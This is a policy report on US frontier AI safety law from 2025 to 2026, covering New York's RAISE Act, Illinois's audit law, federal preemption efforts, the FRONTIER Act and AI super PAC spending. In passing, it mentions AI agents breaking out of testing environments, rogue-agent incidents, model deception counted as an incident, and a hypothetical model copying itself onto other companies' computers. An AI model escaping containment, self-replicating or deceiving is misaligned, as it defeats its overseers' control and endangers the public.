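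The sponsors won some concessions in the final negotiations. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) lists the changes. Some are very small, such as requiring a framework to describe "in detail" how a company "handles" risks, where California's law requires it to describe how the company "approaches" them. More usefully, companies must report an incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and must report when they reasonably believe one has occurred. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) also describes a new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by fees on developers. The office can add reporting and publication duties by regulation, but the law gives it no clear power to forbid a release.

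Hochul's rewrite also changed which companies have the main duties. The test is now a developer's revenue, not its spending on computing as in the June bill, so a company can build a very powerful model and escape those duties until its sales are high enough. The amendments also dropped a clause on smaller models trained on the output of larger ones, which was meant to reach companies such as China's DeepSeek. "They just let China off the hook," one of Lapowsky's sources said. New York might have struggled to enforce the clause against a company in China, but it partly answered an objection advocates often hear, that American rules would handicap only American companies.

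The ban would have mattered most if a company found a serious danger and wanted to release its model anyway. In April 2026 Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public because it was so good at finding software vulnerabilities, and gave it only to vetted organizations. Another company might have released it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, notes that no authority could have compelled Anthropic to withhold the model.

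### Illinois adds an auditor

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The bill had passed by a large margin. Even the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) does not criticize it, and describes it as modeled on the California and New York laws. The Illinois law does not ban dangerous releases either.

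| | RAISE Act as passed (June 2025) | RAISE Act as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous models** | No deployment if the risk is unreasonable | No ban | No ban |
| **Who has the main duties** | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Same as amended New York law |
| **What counts as an incident** | Actual harm, or events that show a higher risk of it | Mostly actual harm, plus some cases of deception by a model | Same as amended New York law |
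| **Independent audits** | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| **Whistleblowers** | No new protection | No new protection | Protected, with an anonymous channel inside the company |
| **Maximum penalty** | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Under the June bill, a model acting without a user's request would have counted as an incident if this gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. That definition might well have covered the AI agents that broke out of their testing environments in 2026, but the amended law, like SB 53, may not.

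Illinois's main addition is a requirement that large developers hire an outside auditor every year. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to publish a safety framework and undergo an audit begin on January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). If a company's 90th day after first qualifying as a large developer falls later than that, its audit requirement begins on that day instead.

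The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version one stage short of the final law, describes how the audits would work. The auditor needs experience with specialists in frontier model safety, and neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other. The company pays for the audit but cannot make payment depend on the result. It must show the auditor whatever the audit reasonably requires, including unredacted versions of its public documents, but it can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. The auditor then reports on whether the company has substantially complied, explains any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

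The audit requirement partly fills the gap in verification that SB 53 left. An auditor may find a skipped test that no journalist or whistleblower would have heard about. But the auditor checks only whether the company follows the law and its own framework, not whether the framework is strict enough or the model is safe, so a company with a lenient framework could pass easily. Illinois also lets the company choose and pay its auditor, a conflict of interest that California has not yet resolved for its own proposed verifiers.

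Advocates had tried to get audits required before. In July 2025 a California Legislature committee added annual audits to SB 53, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to develop, but legislators later removed them. *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, by the legislation-tracking firm MultiState, reports that OpenAI has endorsed the framework the three states share. OpenAI calls building a national standard from state laws "reverse federalism".

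Illinois also tried to keep a weaker federal rule from replacing its audits. All three states let companies follow certain federal standards in place of state requirements, but Illinois will accept a federal standard only if it requires audits at least as strict as its own. This condition binds Illinois officials but not Congress, which could still preempt the whole law.

Similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts had not passed by June 2026, and CSIS described the Michigan bill as far from final approval. Republican representative Sarah Lightner's House Bill 4668 in Michigan would also require annual audits. Massachusetts's S. 2630 is closer to SB 53 and would require companies only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

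### Why the states use the same words

Phillips-Robins and Singer found that New York's amended RAISE Act often copies text directly from California's SB 53, including its definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident and most of its legislative findings. New York's findings list wildfire forecasting among the benefits of AI, although it is a more pressing need in California. Illinois then used virtually the same definition of catastrophic risk.

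CSIS reports that legislators in different states coordinated their bills and that many civil society organizations worked on several of them. Largely the same companies commented on each draft, because few can afford to train frontier models.

Companies had their own reason to want California's law copied. Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) describes how the industry urged New York to adopt it, which would in effect make it a national standard and make stronger measures harder to pass. Julie Samuels, who runs Tech:NYC, argued for the framework that California had "already more or less agreed to". According to the San Francisco Public Press, the people who had lobbied to weaken California's law then turned to New York.

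When a second state copies California's law, the main gain is a second attorney general who can sue, because an AI company that publishes its safety framework to satisfy California has already published it for everyone. Lapowsky compares Hochul's proposal to the industry's earlier campaign to pass weak privacy laws in state after state. Those laws at least gave people rights that other states' privacy laws did not.

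Bores said the final RAISE Act "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety". He was right about the details. New York shortened the reporting deadline and raised the penalty for repeat violations, and Illinois adopted both changes and added audits. But CSIS suggests that SB 53 also had a "lock-in effect", with other bills quickly moving toward the mild version once it existed. Since then, states have mostly adopted disclosure requirements, and the ban on dangerous releases has failed in the two largest technology states.

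### Seoul, Brussels or the companies' own policies

Safety frameworks are older than any of these laws. Anthropic published a "responsible scaling policy" in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with a "preparedness framework" that December. Phillips-Robins and Singer explain that such documents usually sort models into levels of risk and list the precautions the company will take at each level.

Companies made voluntary promises, called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The twenty companies that have signed them agreed to publish safety frameworks and to withhold any model whose risks they judged unacceptable. The European Union passed its binding AI Act at about the same time. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, finished in July 2025, explains how developers of the most capable models can meet the act's broadly worded requirements.

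These documents and the state laws all require or promise a safety framework, an assessment of risks, measures to reduce them, and some form of publication. The details match less well, so these similarities alone don't show that the states copied Seoul or Brussels.

| | EU code of practice | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | Those trained with at least 10^25 operations, or smaller ones that the EU's AI Office designates | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations |
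| **Risks covered** | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, plus large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights | Weapons, cyberattacks and other serious crimes, and loss of control |
| **Outsiders' role** | Evaluate the model, unless it resembles one known to be safe or no suitable evaluator is available | Illinois: audit the company's compliance. California and New York: none required |
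| **Incident reports** | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | California: 15 days. New York and Illinois: 72 hours. All three: 24 hours for imminent danger to life |

The 15-day deadline is the closest match, and Californian drafters may have taken it from Europe, though a shared number is weak evidence of that. New York and Illinois rejected it in favor of the 72-hour deadline in SB 1047, which was already familiar from rules on data breaches. The states' threshold of 10^26 operations comes from an executive order that President Joe Biden issued in October 2023. According to CSIS, the EU's negotiators also used that order as a benchmark, so some of the influence went from the United States to the EU.

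The states also departed from Europe on purpose in at least one respect. Senator Scott Wiener's office boasted in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision* that European companies disclose their safety plans privately to a government agency, while SB 53 requires companies to publish theirs.

There is still a case for foreign influence. In Seoul, twenty companies promised to do what a few were already doing, and it is harder for a company to call a requirement impossible after promising governments it would do the same thing. The RAISE Act's sponsors made this argument about the EU code in August 2025, after Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and others had signed it. In *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*, Gounardes and Bores (2025) said the signatures proved that claims about unworkable safeguards had always been "a lie". They also often cited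 the International AI Safety Report, which draws on expert advisers from 30 countries, as evidence of the danger.

But this uses foreign documents as arguments. The bill had passed two months earlier, before the EU code was final, although drafts had been public since late 2024. The argument also seems to have changed little. Hochul's rewrite kept the framework and the incident reports, which were already in SB 53, and removed the ban.

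The other explanation is that the rules all drew on what companies already did. New York's findings say that the major developers have "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice, and mention neither Seoul nor Europe. Wiener's office said that SB 53 "codifies" companies' voluntary commitments, without saying whether it meant the ones from Seoul. CSIS concludes that the rules evolved together and that Europe did not export its law. Some experts were involved in both the American and European efforts. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, supported SB 1047 and then chaired the working group that drafted the EU code's measures for reducing technical risks. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford co-wrote the report behind SB 53 and was vice chair of the EU group on transparency.

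The second explanation fits the wording and the dates better. Companies had safety policies before Seoul, and SB 1047, which Wiener introduced three months before the summit, already included a requirement for written safety protocols. California would probably have ended up with something like SB 53 without the summit. Seoul may have made the law easier to pass by getting more companies to commit to safety policies, rather than by supplying its text.

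New York's ban is a harder test, because an international text contained something that the final state laws do not. The Seoul pledge to withhold models with unacceptable risks is close in substance to the sentence that Hochul removed. Legislators could cite the pledge and copy a draft from California, but the governor was unwilling to sign the ban over the industry's objections, and better wording from abroad would probably not have changed that. An agreement among governments on what counts as an unacceptable risk might have helped a little with the complaint about vagueness, but the Seoul signatories left that definition to each company.

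International text can formally enter these laws only through a clause on standards. New York's clause requires large developers to describe how they handle "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry consensus best practices" into their frameworks, and California and Illinois have similar clauses. These clauses do not say which standards count or require companies to adopt any of them. Foreign rules also cannot replace the states' own requirements. New York may accept a federal incident-reporting rule as a substitute, but its law has no such provision for a European one.

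If governments agreed on a red line and a standards body turned it into a technical standard, developers in all three states would probably have to address the standard in their frameworks. A company could say that it follows the standard only in part. But if it wrote the limit into its framework, a state attorney general could penalize it for crossing that limit, at least until the company published a new framework without the limit.

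## Congress: the fight over cancelling state AI laws

Congress could cancel the AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with a single statute. Since May 2025, Republicans in Washington have tried several times to pass one. They first proposed a plain ban on state rules, and later proposed cancelling some state laws in exchange for federal duties on AI companies. By early December 2026, none of these proposals had become law, and Congress had not passed any statute that puts binding safety duties on frontier developers.

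### The 99–1 vote

In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into President Trump's "One Big Beautiful Bill", a package of tax and spending changes. The moratorium would have cancelled all state laws aimed specifically at AI and replaced them with "essentially nothing", as LawAI researcher Charlie Bullock writes in *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026). Laws that apply to everybody, such as those against fraud, would have survived.

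The moratorium's supporters chose a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority, without the usual 60 votes to end debate. Everything in such a bill has to concern federal money, so Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, made the ban a condition on grants. According to Insurance Journal (2025), states that regulated AI would lose access only to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the wording put all $42 billion of an existing broadband expansion program at risk.

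Cantwell spent June gathering opponents of the moratorium. By her count, they included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*). On June 18 she held an online discussion with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, and the attorneys general of both their states.

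Over the last weekend of June, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a five-year ban, with exceptions for some laws on subjects such as protecting children and limiting deepfakes, according to Gross (2025), in *Senate votes 99-1 to remove AI moratorium from megabill*. *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, by Andrews, reports that the compromise had momentum until Blackburn backed out and joined Cantwell in proposing to delete the whole provision. In a statement reprinted by Hendrix (2025), in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*, Blackburn warned that the ban could let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She wanted Congress to pass laws on children's online safety and privacy before it stopped states from acting.

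Shortly after 4 a.m. on July 1, during a 27-hour session of amendments, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

That count greatly exaggerates the opposition. Cruz himself had urged his colleagues to remove the provision once his deal collapsed, so senators who liked the moratorium had little reason to go on record for a provision that was going to fail. The contest that mattered was much closer, since Democrats and their allies held 47 seats and needed about four Republicans to join them.

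Republican leaders also had no votes to spare on the main bill. It passed the Senate 51 to 50, with Vice President J.D. Vance breaking the tie, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now*. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, reported that deleting the moratorium removed a major obstacle for some Republicans who were uneasy about voting for a bill that contained it. A few senators who cared about state AI laws could therefore have endangered the president's tax plan.

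### How much of the victory belonged to AI safety groups

AI safety advocates probably contributed little to the moratorium's defeat. Blackburn's reasons for opposing it concerned children, artists (Tennessee has a large music industry) and conservatives who distrust technology companies. Cantwell's examples of good state laws dealt with robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars. Neither senator's statement mentioned weapons or loss of control over AI. Hendrix lists consumer groups, unions, civil rights groups, religious organizations, state legislators and attorneys general among the opponents. AI safety groups also lobbied against the moratorium, but governors and attorneys general were defending their own powers and would have objected anyway.

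Safety groups gained a great deal from the result. In July 2025, California, New York and Illinois had not yet enacted their frontier safety laws. The compromise made exceptions for subjects that Blackburn and many voters cared about, but a law on catastrophic risk would have had trouble qualifying. If she had kept to the deal, she might have protected Tennessee's deepfake laws while leaving California to choose between SB 53 and federal money.

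AI safety advocates therefore depended on allies who had different goals. A later proposal could win over those allies by exempting the state laws they cared about, which would leave fewer people defending the frontier safety laws.

### From the defense bill to an executive order

Republicans tried again within five months. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported in November that they were circulating new language to block enforcement of state AI laws. House leaders considered attaching it to the annual defense bill, which members of both parties are reluctant to vote down. Trump supported the idea, but many state attorneys general and some prominent Republicans, including Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, opposed it. House leaders left the language out of the bill in early December.

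Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on December 11, 2025 that created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. In the order, he also told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered most burdensome and to withhold some leftover broadband money from the states that had them. He asked two federal regulators to consider whether national rules could override state ones.

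A president cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 took effect on schedule three weeks later. The order worked mostly as a threat, and Hochul admitted that it influenced her decision about the RAISE Act. Whether the threat is serious depends on the courts.

In the order, Trump also told his advisers to write a proposal for Congress that left states free to pass child safety laws. The White House published this framework in March 2026. It asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, arguing that development crosses state lines and affects national security. It also advised against creating a new federal AI regulator and did not propose binding safety duties for frontier developers. A bill along these lines would have needed Democratic votes in the Senate, but the framework offered very little to Democrats who wanted AI regulation, and Congress did not enact it.

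### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the 2025 moratorium, spent months looking for a Democratic partner before finding Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. Trahan wrote that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to support a bill.

On June 4 they released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes its main points. The draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. In return, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety frameworks or face penalties of up to $1 million a day. The draft would also require reports of serious incidents and let the Commerce Department's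 AI testing center license independent auditors. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the transparency and auditing sections would also expire after three years.

Bullock calls the draft a true bipartisan compromise, "which means that everyone hates it". Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said it would turn the current minimum for state AI laws into a federal maximum. His group had already bought advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it gave too little to justify preemption. On June 16 more than 200 state legislators asked Congress to remove the preemption clause. According to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan*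 (2026), they included 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent.

Much of the dispute was over which laws the draft would cancel. Trahan's office said the draft would cancel a California law on training data and part of another on watermarks, and that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Bullock, who supports a federal law, thinks a court would interpret the draft as cancelling much more. The draft defined development to include training a model and deciding whether it is safe to release. It also used the phrase "specifically regulating", which no earlier preemption law had used.

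Judges might consider a state law's practical effect as well as its stated subject. In a Supreme Court case that Bullock cites, federal law stopped states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, so California banned the sale of meat from pigs that had been treated inhumanely. The Court struck down the ban because in practice it regulated the slaughterhouses themselves. Similarly, a state might forbid companies to offer children a chatbot that encourages self-harm. That sounds like a rule about selling chatbots, but a court could treat it as a rule about development if a company could comply only by retraining its model.

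Bullock believes the draft would almost certainly have cancelled a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and possibly many states' rules on chatbots for children. Such laws have powerful supporters, and the draft offered them no federal child safety rules in exchange. Its two sponsors had therefore recreated the coalition of 2025.

### A narrower bill and a leaked one

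Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the draft, then introduced the part on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act on July 23. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the new preemption clause covers only state duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting related to catastrophic risk from frontier AI. The summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause targets. The clause expressly exempts laws protecting minors.

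Blackburn's "kids" would therefore keep their state laws, while the AI safety groups would lose theirs. The federal rules those groups would get in return had improved, though. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) applies its main duties to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and taken in more than $50 million. This would cover some companies that are exempt from the main duties in New York and Illinois because their annual sales are below $500 million. The largest developers would also need a federally licensed organization to judge whether their precautions were good enough, which Illinois does not require its auditors to do.

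The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use, even against the developer's wishes, if he found that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. No state has enacted such a power. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, with renewal only on a fresh finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. The power is narrower than the ban Hochul removed in New York, because the danger must be imminent and an official must act.

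Some safety groups changed their minds about the bill. Nat Purser of AVERI, the auditing nonprofit, called it the "strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement published by Capitol Releases. The consumer group Public Knowledge endorsed it too.

In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson objects that preemption would start immediately, while the system of private assessors would take years to build. The new clause also has no expiry date, and the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. Carson adds that a company would make the first decision on whether to release a dangerous model by weighing the benefits against the risks, and that AI companies have a strong incentive to find the benefits larger.

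In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already in Congress, and it would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53 a year earlier, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

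| | June draft | FRONTIER Act (July) | Anthropic draft (leaked in October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State laws cancelled** | Those "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, for three years | Duties on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports, with no end date | Some, in wording Anthropic said it would change |
| **Outside evaluators** | Need a federal license | Need a federal license to assess the largest developers | Need no license |
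| **If a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk** | Mandatory referral to the attorney general | The Commerce Secretary can suspend it, and the company can then challenge the order | The government can block it only after proving the risk to a court |

The last row would matter most in an emergency. If a model had begun copying itself onto other companies' computers, the secretary could order a halt under the FRONTIER Act and defend the decision later. Under the Anthropic draft, government lawyers would first have to persuade a judge, perhaps with evidence that mostly belonged to the company. The court requirement would better protect companies against a hasty or vindictive official, a reasonable worry for a company that had already lost a product to a sudden federal order.

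### The case for one national standard

That order came on June 12, 2026, when the Trump administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its Fable 5 model. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock argues that officials were caught by surprise and improvised with powers designed for other purposes, without giving the company a hearing first. He takes no position on whether Fable was dangerous enough to justify the order. If the federal government is going to intervene in a crisis anyway, he argues, it should have a law that sets out how, and staff who already understand the technology. He wants Congress to start now because that expertise takes years to build.

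Federal officials could also enforce safety rules better than states can. Bullock points out that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, satisfies California's law with a sparse, general safety framework, and California has no realistic way to demand more. The Commerce Department could set minimum standards. In Illinois, auditors who depend on AI companies for fees may compete to be the most lenient, and the state has no explicit power to write rules against this. A federal agency could revoke an auditor's license.

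The sponsors also argue for uniform rules. A company normally trains one model for the whole country, so a strict rule in one state can affect everyone, including people who had no vote there. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, says in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) that the bill would avoid "a fifty-state patchwork". This is a weak complaint about the present laws, since the three states largely copied one another, but it would be much stronger if California capped recursive self-improvement and Texas and New York each adopted a different cap.

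The states' main reply, made by the legislators who wrote to Congress in June, is that a freeze would stop them from responding while AI advanced quickly. Bullock agrees that federal laws have been so much harder to pass than state laws that one written in 2026 might stay in place long after it was out of date. It would cancel the stronger laws that states might otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029. Federal enforcement would also depend on whoever ran the Commerce Department, and its current secretary, Howard Lutnick, has been skeptical about AI safety.

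The states have the better argument on preemption, but not on the need for a federal law. Congress could create a federal regulator and license auditors while letting states go further, as it does in many other areas. Bullock's points about expertise and enforcement would still hold. Only the argument about uniformity requires Congress to cancel state laws, and so far companies have had little to reconcile among those laws. Preemption is in these bills mostly because Republicans and much of the industry want it, and a federal safety law is unlikely to pass without some Republican votes.

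### Why blocking is easier than passing

Supporters of preemption had to get their language through the House, the Senate and negotiations over the larger bill that carried it, so opponents could defeat it by blocking it at any one of these stages. They did so with an amendment in July 2025, and again in December before the defense bill reached a final vote. They did not have to agree on what should replace the state laws, or even on why they wanted to keep them.

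Safety advocates face the same obstacles in Congress. Members have introduced dozens of bills on AI (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as still pending there.

Congress did not act even after the rogue-agent incidents of summer 2026. When AI industry leaders asked for a slowdown that September, Trump called the danger a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could regulate themselves. Senate Majority Leader John Thune was working on a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, but was not sure it would advance, and his deputy, John Barrasso, did not expect a vote. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from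 erecting guardrails* (2026) found that no proposal had enough support to pass. The proposals included a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal for federal testing of advanced AI, and one from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran that would require a kill switch. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only AI measure with a plausible chance before the elections was a fairly weak one on electricity costs.

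The Trump administration has not filled the gap. Its June 2026 order created a voluntary program for testing the hacking abilities of new models. The export controls on Fable 5 were binding, but they applied an old trade power to one company's product and created no general safety duty.

Still, advocates' power to block has won them concessions. In 2025 Republicans offered nothing in return for cancelling state AI laws. By July 2026 Obernolte was offering audits, incident reports and emergency shutdown orders, and asking to cancel far fewer state laws. This change came partly from the need for Democratic votes. Fear of the technology also contributed, since Trahan joined because of Mythos, but the two causes are hard to separate.

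Foreign governments had no visible part in saving the state laws. Members of Congress discussed the European Union's rules during the 2025 hearings, but the people who defeated the moratorium on state laws talked about Tennessee and Washington State, and about the right of states to protect their own residents. On the other side, Johnson warned that America would lose its "edge to China" under a moratorium on AI development. A limit that verifiably bound Chinese laboratories would answer that objection, but it would not persuade a president who thinks the danger is invented.

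### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both chambers and will take control in January 2027. Until then, Republicans could try again to attach preemption to a must-pass bill, though as of early December they do not seem to have succeeded. On the other side, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on November 19, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. She has little time left in this Congress, so the update may be meant mainly as a starting point for January.

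Axios predicted in June that if Democrats won the House, they would probably base a federal law on their own framework instead of the deal that Trahan, a fellow Democrat, made with Obernolte. But House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries cited Trahan's work in September as an example of what the party was doing about AI, so Democrats could still choose her bill.

The new Democratic majorities should make state AI laws considerably safer from preemption. Democratic committee chairs can refuse to schedule a preemption bill, and Democratic leaders can keep preemption language out of the budget and the defense bill. Passing a federal safety law will be much harder. Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, that many new members want strict regulation but that any bill must survive a veto from a president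 who prefers light regulation. Democrats lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, and in the Senate they will need Republican help even to end debate.

That leaves roughly the trade that Obernolte and Trahan had been negotiating. Trump has wanted preemption since 2025 and might sign a bill that included it, and Democrats can now insist on stronger federal duties in return. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the elections but thinks a federal standard is possible. Democrats could also copy the Republicans' 2025 tactic and put safety duties into a defense or spending bill that Trump would not want to veto. They would first need the votes to add those duties, and a few senators could still get them removed.

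## Elections: the New York primary and the 2026 midterms

AI investors, AI companies and safety advocates tried to influence who would sit in the Congress that meets in January 2027, mostly through super PACs. According to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections. More than a quarter of that money went to a single primary in Manhattan.

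### Two networks of super PACs

Leading the Future began in August 2025. It wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. *Leading the Future*, a page in Molly White's Citation Needed spending tracker, describes the group as modeled on the cryptocurrency industry's network, Fairshake, and sharing a strategist with it. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Fairshake's method in 2024 was to collect a huge sum, use it to punish candidates who favored regulating the industry, and reward friends in both parties.

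Public First followed a few months later to counter Leading the Future. It wants stronger safeguards, and its parent group opposes freezing state laws without adequate federal protections. Brad Carson, who also heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, leads its Democratic arm, and Chris Stewart, a former congressman from Utah, leads its Republican arm.

The spending figures below for Leading the Future come from Citation Needed. Those for Public First come from *Jobs and Democracy PAC* and *Defending Our Values PAC*, two pages of a tracker run by Transformer, a publication that covers AI politics.

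| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| **Largest known donors** | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna ($25 million together) | Anthropic ($20 million to the parent nonprofit); Anthropic's chief executive and staff (about $3.2 million to the super PACs) |
| **Democratic arm** | Think Big, which spent $18.7 million | Jobs and Democracy PAC, which spent $18.5 million |
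| **Republican arm** | American Mission, which spent $16.3 million | Defending Our Values, which spent $7.9 million |
| **Nonprofit that need not name its donors** | Build American AI | Public First Action |

Late in the campaign, Leading the Future added another arm, Building the Future, to support candidates who favored data centers. Building the Future began advertising in mid-October and spent $2.5 million.

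Both networks have announced larger sums than these. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million. Its super PACs, however, have reported only about $81 million. Public First Action said it had raised $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Outsiders cannot check either claim because each network includes a nonprofit with secret donors.

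### The Bores primary

The two networks fought hardest over the June 23, 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, the state legislator who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Other safety groups brought the total on his side to $19 million, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). Micah Lasher, another state legislator, won with 39 percent of the vote, and Bores came second.

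Adam Kovacevich, who runs Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that both networks were partly trying to signal to other politicians. Leading the Future wanted to warn legislators that it would target them if they pushed for AI regulation without the industry's input. Public First wanted to show that it would support legislators who did so, and it hoped to boast that it had elected "a vocal AI regulation champion".

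Leading the Future spent money to defeat Bores, and he lost. But Lasher, who won, had also campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue the same AI rules as Bores. On election night he told both companies, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you". Nobody knows how many votes Bores would have received if the industry had ignored him, so Leading the Future cannot show that its advertisements caused his defeat. Observers had expected Lasher to win anyway, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had backed him with $10 million.

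Public First spent nearly twice as much as its rival, but its candidate lost. That is a poor return, but the result does not mean voters rejected AI safety, because the two leading candidates largely agreed about it. A Manhattan Democrat who worried about AI could vote for Lasher without compromising on that issue.

Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's article. A losing candidate has an obvious reason to say this, but Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) similarly credits industry-backed groups with making AI more visible to voters. That visibility did not make AI a priority. In a survey that Rogelberg cites, AI had risen faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th of 39.

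The primary may have affected politicians more than voters. One insider guessed that the campaign against Bores had already scared Governor Hochul. A legislator considering a similar bill now knows that it could draw $8 million of attack advertisements, and that even $15 million in help may not be enough. This influence is hard to measure because there is no record of the bills that legislators are afraid to introduce.

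### Does the safety side depend on Anthropic?

Lasher was not alone in treating the two networks as tools of rival companies. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* describes a cynical view in which the primary was a fight over which companies would get to influence future law. Citation Needed's *Public First* reports that critics think Anthropic is pushing policies that would benefit its own business. If they are right, a candidate backed by Public First is as much an industry candidate as one backed by Leading the Future.

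Anthropic gave a different reason for its gift. According to the public radio station WYSU (2026), the company said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while "vast resources" went to groups that opposed more regulation. The laws that Public First defends would also bind Anthropic, and their main duties exempt small developers, so they would do little to hold back start-ups. But Anthropic would have to do little more to comply, since it already had a safety framework.

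Public First's best answer is that Anthropic gave the $20 million on the condition that it not be used to influence federal elections, as Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* notes. By the end of September, Public First Action had given about $23 million to the network's two party arms, according to Transformer's trackers. If the group kept to the condition, all of that money came from other donors.

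This answer is weaker than it looks, because a gift that pays for a group's educational work frees its other money for elections. The nonprofit's donors other than Anthropic are also secret, so the public cannot tell whether they have a stake in Anthropic. Gifts made directly to the super PACs are on record. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million, and five of his employees gave a total of about $2.2 million.

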